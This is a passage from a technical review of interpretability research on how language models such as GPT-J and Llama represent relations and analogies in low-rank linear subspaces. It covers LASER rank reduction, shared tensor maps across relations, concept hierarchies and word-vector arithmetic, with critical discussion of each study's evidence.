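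Results on the training subjects alone can't show that a low rank is enough. If there are fewer subjects than dimensions and no subject's state is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe of rank two can send each subject to any point on the circle, so it can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The test has to use new subjects, ideally alongside a control with arbitrary labels. Hernandez and Andreas ran such a control and found that parts of speech needed seven dimensions, while arbitrary labels needed 256. The seven dimensions therefore reflect how BERT arranges words, though they don't indicate the number of labels.

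### Cutting the model's own weights

All the maps so far describe a model without changing it, but Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, truncated the model's weight matrices. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), needs no further training and has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the share of the rank to keep. In an early experiment on GPT-J, cutting the attention matrices did little harm but brought little gain, so the team concentrated on the two matrices of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). They tried both matrices at every layer with seven shares from 90% down to 1%, using a fifth of each data set to choose the settings and the rest to measure the result.

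The models are old now, but the results drew attention because accuracy often rose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the best single reduction in rank.

| Test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts from Wikidata) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| BigBench WikidataQA (facts from Wikidata) | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
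| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER (whether a claim is true) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Bias in Bios (gender of a person described) | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |

On CounterFact, the best rank reduction for GPT-J was in the input matrix of the last layer's MLP. The paper's table of settings lists the remaining rank as 1% of the original, which would be about 40, but the caption gives it as 4. Reducing rank in several layers at once raised accuracy by another 5.2 percentage points. In most cases the best reduction was in a later layer, and reductions in early MLP layers hurt performance.

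The gains on CounterFact were largest for facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together in GPT-J's training data. The model also answered rephrased questions more consistently. It became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures prediction error, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to the rank of MLP input matrices.

Cutting a matrix to rank 40 limits what one MLP can read from the hidden state, but the hidden state also passes around the MLP unchanged, and the other 27 layers keep their full matrices. By the last layer, the model may already have retrieved the answer. The rank left in the matrix is therefore a different quantity from the rank of a map from subject to object, and the cut does not show that the facts occupy 40 dimensions.

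#### The removed components

Sharma and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER reduced the matrix's rank. The original model had often answered these with common words such as "the" or "of". When the team did the reverse and kept only the components with small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matrix contains several conflicting answers, which combine into a common word when all components are present.

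Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a simpler explanation. They argue that MLPs tend to learn which words usually follow one another, such as "the" after "in", while attention gathers information from earlier in the text. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After LASER, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300.

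The researchers tested the idea under controlled conditions by training a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. In each sequence, a trigger token was followed, with equal probability, by a fixed noise token or a target token that changed from sequence to sequence. The model learned to predict the noise token about half the time. When the researchers removed the second layer's MLP, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the link between the trigger and the noise, and attention had found the target.

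On this account, the model could already produce the answer, and LASER makes it easier to see. An answer that starts with "the" can still be correct, as in "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain", so whether "the" counts as a mistake depends on the scoring. On CounterFact, GPT-J could generate only one token, so "the" was always marked wrong. Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens and was marked correct if the answer appeared anywhere among them. GPT-J gained 10.9 points and Llama 2 only 2.0, which fits this explanation. But GPT-J also gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it could generate up to ten tokens, so scoring can't explain everything.

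The larger gains on rare facts fit either explanation. Removing conflicting answers could bring out facts the model has learned only weakly. But the correct answer to a question about a rare fact probably also starts with a lower score, so "the" outscores it more often.

Low rank itself may not be essential, since much of the gain may come from weakening the late MLPs by any means. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues set the weights closest to zero in a matrix to exactly zero, which generally leaves the rank high. This improved GPT-J on CounterFact in a similar way. Removing the layer could also work better than keeping its full matrix, although the low-rank version was better still.

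#### Later work on rank reduction

*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to LASER, also suggests that the gain has more to do with the form of the answers than with stored facts. The researchers wanted to avoid LASER's slow search through every layer. They found that 100 examples were enough to choose which matrices to cut in GPT-J and RoBERTa, and attributed this to the question format, which repeats throughout a data set while the content varies. If the method mainly recovered individual facts, 100 examples would be a small basis for choosing the settings for thousands of others. One of the team also worked on LASER, so this is more an extension of the method than an independent replication.

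Their search uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each singular value,

∂L/∂σ_i = u_iᵀ G v_i,

where G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. One backward pass gives this number for every matrix. The paper treats negative values as a sign that a component should go. With the usual definition of a derivative, a negative value means the opposite, because increasing σ_i would then lower the loss. This makes it less clear why the rule works, but the final choice still depends on the accuracy that the researchers measured after each cut.

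They also divided some matrices into blocks of rows and truncated each block separately, which raised accuracy by up to 24.6 percentage points. Four blocks of rank 10 can form a matrix of rank 40, so this allows a higher overall rank than truncating the whole matrix to rank 10. Again, the benefit doesn't depend on the whole matrix having the lowest possible rank.

Components with small singular values can also matter for ordinary text. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) divided the singular values of each weight matrix into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest values always did the most harm. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some groups of larger values. This suggests that small components aren't just noise, and it fits the rise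 in perplexity that Sharma and colleagues measured. It doesn't contradict LASER, which usually cuts a single matrix and chooses the cut for one task.

*Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to tensors and chooses a separate rank for each layer. It keeps higher ranks in the early and late layers and reduces rank most in the middle layers, because the singular values there usually fall off faster. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the most useful cut was in the last layer, so the layers that are easiest to compress are not necessarily the ones where a cut improves the answers.

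## Testing whether relations share dimensions

The rank of one relation's map gives no information about which directions another relation uses. Suppose each of the 47 relations has a map of rank ten in GPT-J. Together, the maps use ten of the model's 4,096 dimensions if they all read the same ten directions, and 470 if all their directions are independent. A rank sweep on each relation could give the same curves in both cases, so researchers have to compare the maps with one another to tell the cases apart.

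Two relations can share some dimensions but not others. The maps for a country's capital and its currency might read the same input directions, which identify the country, but write to different output directions. The maps for a country's language and a person's native language might read different input directions but write to the same output directions. Two maps can also be so similar that one can replace the other.

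### Comparing two subspaces

The most direct comparison uses the singular value decomposition. Truncate the maps of relations A and B to rank r, and let the columns of V_A and V_B be their r input directions. The singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The smallest angle is the one between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages these cosines to compare the subspaces that Llama uses in different arithmetic-like tasks. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, average their squares:

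overlap(A, B) = (1/r) ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. Both measures are 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that have one line in common and are otherwise perpendicular have cosines of 1 and 0, so their overlap is 0.5.

Neither measure is zero for unrelated subspaces. The expected overlap of two random r-dimensional subspaces is r divided by the length of the hidden state, which gives 0.04 for 160 directions out of 4,096. The two measures also have different baselines. For random 16-dimensional subspaces in the same space, the average cosine is about 0.05, while the average squared cosine is 0.004.

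Directions that many relations share may carry something other than the relations' content. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied facts stated in the prompt, such as who eats what. Zhou measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changes when the question is about the second fact instead of the first, and averaged this change over many prompts. Adding the average change to the hidden state for a question about a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Across six relations, a vector computed only from sentences with "eats", rescaled for each relation, performed within five percentage points of the relation's own vector. The relations can share this direction because it encodes a fact's position in the list.

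### One tensor for all the maps

Christ and colleagues tested for sharing by compressing all the maps together. If you stack the 47 matrices of GPT-J like sheets of paper, you get a three-way tensor, a block of numbers with one index for the input coordinate, one for the output coordinate and one for the relation. It contains

47 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 788 million numbers.

They replaced this block with a small network of four parts, three projections and a core:

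1. The subject projection reduces the subject's hidden state s from 4,096 numbers to, say, 50.
2. The relation projection reduces a vector for the relation, also with 4,096 numbers, to a code c of, say, eight numbers.
3. The core holds eight matrices T₁ to T₈, each 50 by 50. The network adds them up with the eight numbers of the code as weights, and multiplies the reduced subject by the sum.
4. The output projection expands the resulting 50 numbers to 4,096, which the decoder head can read.

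Written as one matrix, the map for relation R is

W_R = P_out (c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + c₈T₈) P_in,

where P_in is the subject projection and P_out is the output projection. To include a bias, they append a constant 1 to the subject's vector. Only the code c differs between relations. All the maps therefore read the same 50 input directions, write to the same 50 output directions and combine the same eight matrices.

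This structure is known as a Tucker decomposition. *TuckER* (Balažević, Allen and Hospedales, 2019) used it to predict missing facts in databases, and describes the core as a shared pool of prototype relation matrices. As in Paccanaro and Hinton's work, training also fitted the vectors for subjects and objects. The decomposition isn't unique, because mixing the prototypes and changing the codes to compensate gives the same maps, so there is no reason to expect a single prototype to stand for gender or country.

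The digits on a circle from the first section show how few prototypes a family of relations can need. Adding X rotates the circle by 36X degrees, and every such rotation is a combination of two matrices:

W_X = cos(36° × X) I + sin(36° × X) Q,

where I is the identity and Q is a quarter turn. For "+3", the weights are −0.31 and 0.95. Ten relations, each with a matrix of rank two, therefore need only two prototypes and one plane.

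#### The parameter count

With input, relation and output dimensions of 50, 8 and 50, the network has

4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 442,368 + 20,000 = 462,368

numbers, or about 0.46 million. The example shows only the size of such a network and doesn't correspond to a reported score. The table compares it with separate maps for the 47 relations, leaving out the biases.

| Storage | Numbers | Highest possible rank of each map |
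|---|---|---|
| Full matrices | 788 million | 4,096 |
| Separate maps of rank 100 | 38.5 million | 100 |
| Separate maps of rank 2 | 0.77 million | 2 |
| Separate maps of rank 1 | 0.39 million | 1 |
| Shared network with dimensions 50, 8 and 50 | 0.46 million | 50 |

With about half a million parameters, separate maps can have only rank one. The shared network allows each map a rank of up to 50, but all the maps have to use the same 50 input and 50 output directions.

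Christ and colleagues also tried a variant with three small tensors joined in a triangle instead of one core. The paper's formula for the variant's size doesn't match the tensor shapes in the paper. With the same three dimensions and joints of size 50, tensors of those shapes contain 270,000 numbers, but the formula gives 60,000. Using the larger count would raise the total from 0.50 million to 0.71 million, still tiny compared with 788 million.

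#### Training and results

Christ and colleagues kept GPT-J fixed and trained each network to make the first token of the correct object more probable when the network's output was passed through GPT-J's decoder head. They tried 2 to 100 dimensions for the relation and 10 to 300 for the subject and the output.

They compared shared networks with two baselines. The first was a separate low-rank map for each relation, trained on the same objective with ranks from 2 to 100. The second was a set of Jacobian maps, each computed from eight examples, with a mean faithfulness of 0.41 (measured here against the correct answer). Shared networks with fewer than a million parameters clearly outperformed both.

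The separate low-rank maps are the fairer comparison, because the Jacobian maps come from very few examples and may score lower when they reproduce GPT-J's mistakes.

Christ and colleagues also tried passing the relation's vector through a small nonlinear network before the projection. This consistently gave worse results, so a linear code for each relation was enough.

### Compression with separate directions

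A shared network can work well even if the language model uses different directions for different relations. Suppose the subjects of relation A differ only in the first coordinate of the hidden state, with states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the subjects of relation B differ only in the second, with states (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two directions have zero overlap. But a single input direction that adds the two coordinates gives 1 and −1 for both relations, because one coordinate is always zero. Training can find this direction and merge two separate subspaces into one.

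The success of a network with 50 input dimensions therefore shows that 50 shared measurements are enough to find the answers, but not that GPT-J itself uses the same 50 directions for instruments and capitals. An editing experiment could help determine whether it does. In the example, an edit along the shared direction changes both coordinates, so half of its squared length falls on a coordinate that the relation doesn't use. Christ and colleagues measured only faithfulness, so the question remains open.

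Memorisation may also have contributed. Fitting training pairs is easier than finding structure in them, and the paper measures performance on new subjects in a separate experiment. In a further test on arithmetic relations, Christ and colleagues replaced the relations' vectors with random ones. The network still learned the training pairs perfectly but did far worse on held-out pairs. A network can therefore score highly on training pairs even when the relation vectors contain no information about how the relations resemble one another.

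When random vectors replaced GPT-J's hidden states for subjects and objects, networks of the same small size couldn't learn even the training pairs and scored close to zero. The compression therefore depends on how GPT-J arranges its hidden states.

### Applying each map to other relations

To find out why the maps compress so well, Christ and colleagues used each relation's map on the subjects of every other relation. They call this cross-evaluation. The result is a square table with the entries

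F(j, l) = faithfulness of relation j's map on the subjects of relation l.

If the maps were specific to their relations, only the diagonal would have high scores. For the original 47 relations this is mostly true, but several scores off the diagonal are above 0.7. The maps also form blocks of relations that can stand in for one another. The team found more such blocks in the extended set of 79 relations:

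- **Gender.** The maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, a university degree and an occupation all score around 0.65 on one another's subjects. On characteristics, the occupation map does better than the map fitted to characteristics.
- **Country.** Maps from landmarks to countries and from languages to countries work on each other's subjects.
- **Antonym.** Maps for the opposites of adjectives and of nouns are interchangeable in the same way.
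- **Copying.** Relations in which the answer is part of the subject's name, such as the mathematician after whom a theorem is named, also form a block. A map that copies part of the name works for all of them.

The same kind of block structure appears in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties. On this account, the map for "city in country" reads a country property that GPT-J adds to the hidden states of many kinds of subject, including cities, dishes, landmarks and personal names, and the map contains nothing about cities themselves.

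#### How far the blocks support the property account

The country block is stronger evidence than the gender block. The gender relations have only two answers, "woman" and "man", so a map that gives the more common answer every time is right for at least half of the subjects. A score of 0.65 isn't far above that, and the biases alone could make the maps look interchangeable. Guessing the right country from dozens is much harder. A simple control would be to repeat the cross-evaluation with the matrix set to zero, leaving only the bias.

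Some groups of relations that the team expected to share a property didn't. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for social roles such as occupations and one for the names of people such as authors and athletes. The age relations had nothing in common, because they call for different types of answer, such as the young of an animal and the age at which a famous person died. Relations on the same topic therefore don't always share a property, and even when they have the same two possible answers, as the gender relations do, one map may not work for every kind of subject.

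Other matches are accidental. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as their adjective.

The property account is harder to reconcile with relations that require different answers of the same type for the same subject, such as a country's capital and its largest city. Rohweder and colleagues' map for capitals was right for just over half of the countries whose capital isn't their largest city. A property as coarse as "city in this country" wouldn't single out the capital, so the maps may extract finer properties than the blocks suggest, at least for some relations.

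Cross-evaluation can also miss dimensions that relations share. A map from countries to capitals outputs cities, so it scores zero on currencies even if both relations use the same input directions. This may be why the original set of 47 relations has few blocks but still compresses well. Christ and colleagues think the advantage over separate low-rank maps suggests that the relations have common structure beyond similar meanings. The cross-evaluation is consistent with this, but training may also have merged separate directions, as in the example above.

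#### Shared neurons

Another way to look for sharing is to study individual neurons. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 12 of Hernandez and colleagues' relations. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons in Llama-2's feed-forward networks whose activity best distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. They then set those neurons' activity to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts from every relation.

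In the 7B model, the father and mother relations shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although they also share many subjects. Occupation and sport position shared 297, with almost no overlap in subjects. Two random selections of 3,000 from the model's 835,584 feed-forward neurons would share about 11. This comparison somewhat overstates the sharing, because most of the selected neurons come from the middle layers, which are a smaller pool.

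Switching off one relation's neurons didn't reliably harm accuracy on another relation, even when the two had high overlap. In both the 7B and 13B models, switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport badly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can infer the position. Switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another. The effects differed considerably between the two models.

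These neurons don't correspond directly to the directions in a linear map. Liu and colleagues averaged the neurons' activity over the whole prompt, so some may respond to the wording of the question rather than to the subject.

### New subjects and new relations

Compression is more convincing if the compressed maps also work on subjects they weren't trained on. Christ and colleagues trained a network on three-quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Their baseline always gave the most common answer for each relation.

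On the extended set, mean faithfulness for new subjects was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the baseline. The network beat the baseline on 49 of the 79 relations, tied on eight and did worse on the other 22. On the original set, it did at least as well as the baseline on 34 of the 47 relations. The network thus extracts some information about new subjects, but for more than a quarter of the relations, ignoring the subject would have worked better.

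In a harder test, the network had to produce a suitable map from the vector for a relation left out of its training. Its maps did better than always giving the most common answer on 15 of 20 such relations from the extended set. They also beat the Jacobian map on 12 of the 20, even though the Jacobian map used eight examples of the relation and the network used none.

These successes came only from relations with a near-equivalent in the training set. If a network has learned a map for landmarks and countries, it can use almost the same map for urban areas and countries. It only has to recognise which block a new relation belongs to. It failed on relations outside the blocks, and adding the nonlinear network for relation vectors didn't help much with those either.

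Christ and colleagues got much better results with arithmetic. They used 25 relations of the form "number plus X" and 25 of the form "number minus X", such as adding 6 or subtracting 17. They held out a quarter of the relations, and mean faithfulness over three runs was 0.99 on the training relations and 0.96 on the held-out ones.

Arithmetic relations have an order that factual relations lack, so a network can find the map for an unseen number between those for its neighbours. It could do this by rotating the circle of digits. If the relation's code contains the cosine and sine of the right angle, the same two prototypes give the rotation for a number that was never in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the network uses rotations. Factual relations have no obvious counterpart, because no relation lies halfway between "plays the instrument" and "headquarters". Christ and colleagues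 think that broader generalisation would require a much denser sample of relations and a linear arrangement of their maps.

### Subspaces for concept hierarchies

Sakata and colleagues studied a different form of similarity, using hierarchies of concepts such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The hierarchies came from five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. An item relates to its parent category in roughly the same way at every step ("is part of" or "is a"), but the researchers fitted a separate map for each level of each domain.

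They used Chanin and colleagues' method, with eight examples per map and one direction per parent category. They also split the training and test data by branch. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so a map fitted to cities in Europe had to work for cities in Japan.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below. The support vector machine had some of the test data in its training set, because it can't predict categories it hasn't seen.

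| Domain | Accuracy, linear maps | Accuracy, support vector machine | Causality, linear maps | Causality, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

These causality scores come from multiple-choice prompts. With plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", the linear maps' causality was 17 to 30 points higher in every domain, so the prompt format has a large effect on how well the edits work.

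When Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of the pseudo-inverse, accuracy and causality peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions. They selected ranks of 128 for Llama 3.2 3B, 160 for Llama 3.1 8B, 192 for Qwen3 8B and 256 for Qwen3 14B, or 4% to 5% of the hidden state's dimensions. As with Chanin and colleagues' results, noise in the estimated map may partly explain this peak.

#### Different directions in each domain

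Sakata and colleagues then fitted maps in one domain and tested them in another. Accuracy often remained fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The maps' input directions also overlapped less across domains than within them. They conclude that the directions that influence the model's answer are largely specific to a domain.

The overlap formula suggests why accuracy could be high even when causality is low. It gives the average share of an edit's squared length that lies in the other domain's subspace. With an overlap of 0.1, an edit computed from the location map would have about a tenth of its squared length in the directions that matter for persons, so its component in those directions would be about 32% as long as the whole edit. Since the team fixed the size of the edits relative to the hidden state, the useful part would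 be only a third as strong as in the original domain. Classification depends only on which category has the largest dot product, so a weak component can still be enough if it favours the right category.

#### Similar shapes in separate subspaces

The domains use different directions, but the category vectors seem to be arranged similarly in each. In plots of the main principal directions, categories from the same branch cluster together, and within a branch the vectors separate by level.

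Sakata and colleagues measured this similarity with persistent homology. They grew a ball around every category vector and recorded the radii at which clusters merged and loops appeared or closed. These radii describe the shape of a set of points regardless of its position or orientation. The distance between the records for two domains was usually between 0.3 and 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews.

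These distances aren't conclusive evidence of a shared hierarchy, because some of the difference may come from how the team processed the vectors. They averaged the category vectors and scaled them to length one after applying the truncated inverse, but took the noun vectors directly from the hidden states. A better control would apply the same steps to randomly assigned categories, to show how much similarity the method produces by itself.

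If the result holds, it describes a different kind of sharing from the blocks that Christ and colleagues found. For example, four points could lie at the corners of a square in the first two coordinates of a hidden state, and four more at the corners of an equal square in the next two. The squares have the same shape, but their subspaces have zero overlap, and a map that uses only the first two coordinates gives the same output for all four corners of the second square. Relations in the country block are more like two sets of points in the same plane, where one map works for both.

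Relations need fewer dimensions in total only if they share directions. Five domains with rank-160 subspaces would use 160 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions if the subspaces were identical. If the subspaces were separate, the domains would use up to 800, no matter how similar the shapes inside them were.

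## Measuring the dimensions of an analogy

An analogy question has the form "A is to B as C is to D", with D missing. The first pair shows a relation, and applying that relation to C gives D. There are three common models of this step. The first adds a vector to C, the second multiplies C by a matrix, and the third matches two whole sets of entities by the relations inside each set. The number of dimensions an analogy takes depends on which model is right.

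### One analogy under three models

Take "hot is to cold as dry is to wet", and give each word two coordinates. The first stands for the topic, with 2 for temperature and 5 for moisture. The second is 1 or −1 and separates the two opposites:

hot = (2, 1), cold = (2, −1), dry = (5, 1), wet = (5, −1).

The added vector is cold − hot = (0, −2). Adding it to "dry" gives (5, −1), which is "wet". The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) keeps the topic and reverses the sign, so it also turns "dry" into "wet".

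Reversing the second pair gives "hot is to cold as wet is to dry". Adding the vector now gives (5, −3), which is 2 away from "wet", the nearest word, and 4 away from "dry". The matrix gives (5, 1), which is correct. No single vector can represent "opposite" in both directions, because it would have to equal its own negative.

Adding the same vector to every subject also fails when many subjects share an answer. The vectors for two African landmarks are exactly as far apart after the addition as before, so they can't both equal the vector for "Africa". A matrix can give both landmarks the same output by mapping the difference between their vectors to zero.

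For an added vector, the rank of W − I is zero. For the "opposite" matrix, W − I has the rows (0, 0) and (0, −2), so its rank is one.

An added vector has the advantage over a matrix that one pair determines it completely. The minimum-norm matrix that maps "hot" to "cold", for example, has rank one and maps every word to a multiple of "cold". Fitting a useful matrix therefore takes more pairs, or derivatives of the model.

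The third model needs no example pair. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun corresponds to the nucleus because planets orbit the sun and electrons orbit the nucleus. Formally, a correspondence F must preserve relations, so if x has relation r to y, then F(x) has relation r to F(y). This condition specifies which entities correspond but not how to compute the answer, so a model could align two sets of entities and still compute the answer by adding a vector.

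### Morphology without the bias

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* compares a matrix alone with a matrix plus a bias. It uses the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations cover inflection (plurals and verb forms), derivation ("teach" and "teacher"), encyclopedic knowledge and word meaning. The researchers turned the pairs into prompts and averaged Jacobians over eight examples, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They then scored W s and β W s + b, with β = 7, on the remaining pairs. The version without a bias needs no β because scaling W s doesn't change which token ranks first.

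| Relations (GPT-J) | Faithfulness of W s | Faithfulness of β W s + b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

These figures are averages of four runs, each scored at its best subject layer between 3 and 9, which slightly favours both maps. Llama-7b showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tried adding vectors without multiplying by W. This failed on morphology but did better on encyclopedic and semantic relations. They conclude that morphology is mainly multiplicative and that other relations combine multiplication and addition. The matrix W also handles irregular words, turning "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women".

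Some of the 90% may come from scoring only the first token. The answers for adjectives with the prefix "over" have just four different first tokens, so a map can score well while ignoring most of the adjective. With suffixes, the answer can start with the stem, so copying the stem may count as a success. In a separate count of complete forms, the top prediction was the full plural for all 42 nouns, but the full "-ness" form for only 7 of 48 adjectives. For 35 of the other 41 adjectives, it was just the stem.

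The researchers tested Llama-7b in eight more languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from long chains of suffixes. On plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full formula 68%. On the typical colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full formula 70%. Adding the bias b to s without the matrix scored 45% on colours, though this may partly reflect a few common answers. The bias thus matters much less for plurals than for colours, although 56% is well below the English average.

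A good linear fit doesn't imply a low rank. A map for plurals has to preserve the noun's identity, and the 50 plurals have 47 different first tokens, so the data don't force a low rank, unlike the data for a relation with five answers. The study did not truncate W, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the plural map needs.

### Why extra dimensions can spoil an analogy

There is a more exact theory for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. These vectors are not transformer hidden states, which change with the context and the layer. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from the co-occurrence matrix

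M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear close together. An entry of 1 means that they do so as often as chance predicts. The best K-dimensional word vectors for approximating M with dot products come from its K largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, so changing K is a kind of rank sweep.

In their theoretical model, each word is a list of attributes with values of 1 or −1, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. With two attributes in the simplest version,

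M = (1 + s₁a₁a₁′)(1 + s₂a₂a₂′),

where a₁ and a₂ describe one word, a₁′ and a₂′ the other, and s₁ and s₂ are the attributes' strengths, between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which correspond to four coordinates for each word:

(1, √s₁ a₁, √s₂ a₂, √(s₁s₂) a₁a₂).

Let a₁ be gender and a₂ royalty. The table leaves out the square roots.

| Word | Gender | Royalty | Gender × royalty |
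|---|---|---|---|
| King | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| King − man + woman | 1 | 1 | −3 |

With the first three coordinates, the arithmetic gives "queen" exactly. The fourth coordinate is correct for each word, but the arithmetic fails on it because it is a product of two attributes. If both strengths are 0.5, the result is 2 away from "queen" but only about 1.73 from "king" and "woman", so adding the fourth dimension makes the answer wrong. An exact copy of M still requires that dimension, so it isn't noise.

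Sometimes no K includes every attribute without also including products of attributes. Suppose three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so it enters before the third attribute. Any K large enough for analogies about the third attribute therefore includes this product, which spoils other analogies.

Taking logarithms removes the products:

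log M = log(1 + s₁a₁a₁′) + log(1 + s₂a₂a₂′).

Since a₁a₁′ can only be 1 or −1, the first term is a constant plus a multiple of a₁a₁′, and the second has the same form. With d attributes, the matrix has rank at most d + 1, and every dimension is either constant or linear in the attributes. In simulations with eight attributes, accuracy was 100% whenever K was at least 8.

Even with logarithms, once K exceeds the number of attributes, further dimensions fit random errors in the counts, and accuracy eventually falls. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that the fall begins when K is of the order of 2^(d/2)/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. With eight attributes and σ = 0.5, that is about 32 of the 256 possible dimensions. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithmic version was more accurate than the raw one, and its accuracy levelled off at high K.

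Removing all co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" barely lowered analogy accuracy on Wikipedia. In the model, these pairs make up a tiny part of the matrix, and the contexts the words share with the rest of the vocabulary determine the gender dimension.

The theory also shows that a sweep over K can overstate how many dimensions a relation uses. Gender always takes one dimension in this model, but if 49 other dimensions are stronger, gender analogies fail until K reaches 50. The K at which accuracy rises then gives the dimension's position in order of strength, not the number of dimensions the relation uses. This is untested in transformers. The theory also leaves out hierarchical attributes and words with several meanings.

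### Added vectors in Llama-2-7b

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the same arithmetic on transformer hidden states. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the hidden state at the word's last token. They then checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. On raw hidden states, Llama-2-7b reached 47% accuracy.

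Filtering the hidden states beforehand raised this to 80%. The filter is the sum of the matrices of 80 concept induction heads, which are attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words. Each head multiplies the hidden state by its matrix, which has rank 128 or less. A second filter, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plurals of nouns worked with either filter, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the second.

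For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when prompted with five examples. It failed on opposites, for the reason shown in the small example above. On some grammatical tasks, the word nearest to the result was often one of the three in the question. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither filter did better than the sum of all attention heads.

Vector arithmetic can succeed on verb forms even though the morphology study found that morphology needs a matrix, because the two experiments compare different states. Feucht and colleagues take both words from the same layer, so their arithmetic has to find only the difference between them. The morphology study goes from a middle-layer state to the final state that predicts the answer, so an added vector would also have to replace everything the layers in between do.

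This study swept the rank of the summed filters at the best layer for each task. Cutting them from full rank, 4,096, to rank 256 didn't reduce accuracy, so a few hundred dimensions hold enough information about words for all these analogies. The sweep doesn't measure the rank of a relation, because the same filter is used for every relation in a task and the relation is still one added vector.

### Thirty principal components

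Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, looked for the arithmetic inside prompts with examples. They gave six models five pairs, such as countries and capitals, followed by a new query. For each layer, they projected the hidden states onto 30 principal components and fitted

a = αq + βs + γ

separately for each component. Here q, s and a are the coordinates of the query word, the separator before the answer, and the answer itself. The fit used 1,000 examples per task, and R² gives the share of the variation in a that it explains.

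The average of the three best R² values ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 across all models and tasks. Shuffling the answers lowered it to 0.02 or less. Lee and Vijayan conclude that simple vector operations in a subspace can solve these tasks.

The high values may simply reflect each example's position in the prompt. The query, separator and answer of one example sit close together, so any component that tracks position gives them similar coordinates, whatever the words mean. Shuffling answers across all examples destroys this pattern too, so a stricter control would shuffle them only among examples in the same position. Three well-predicted components are also weak evidence about the other 27, which may be needed to tell one capital from another.

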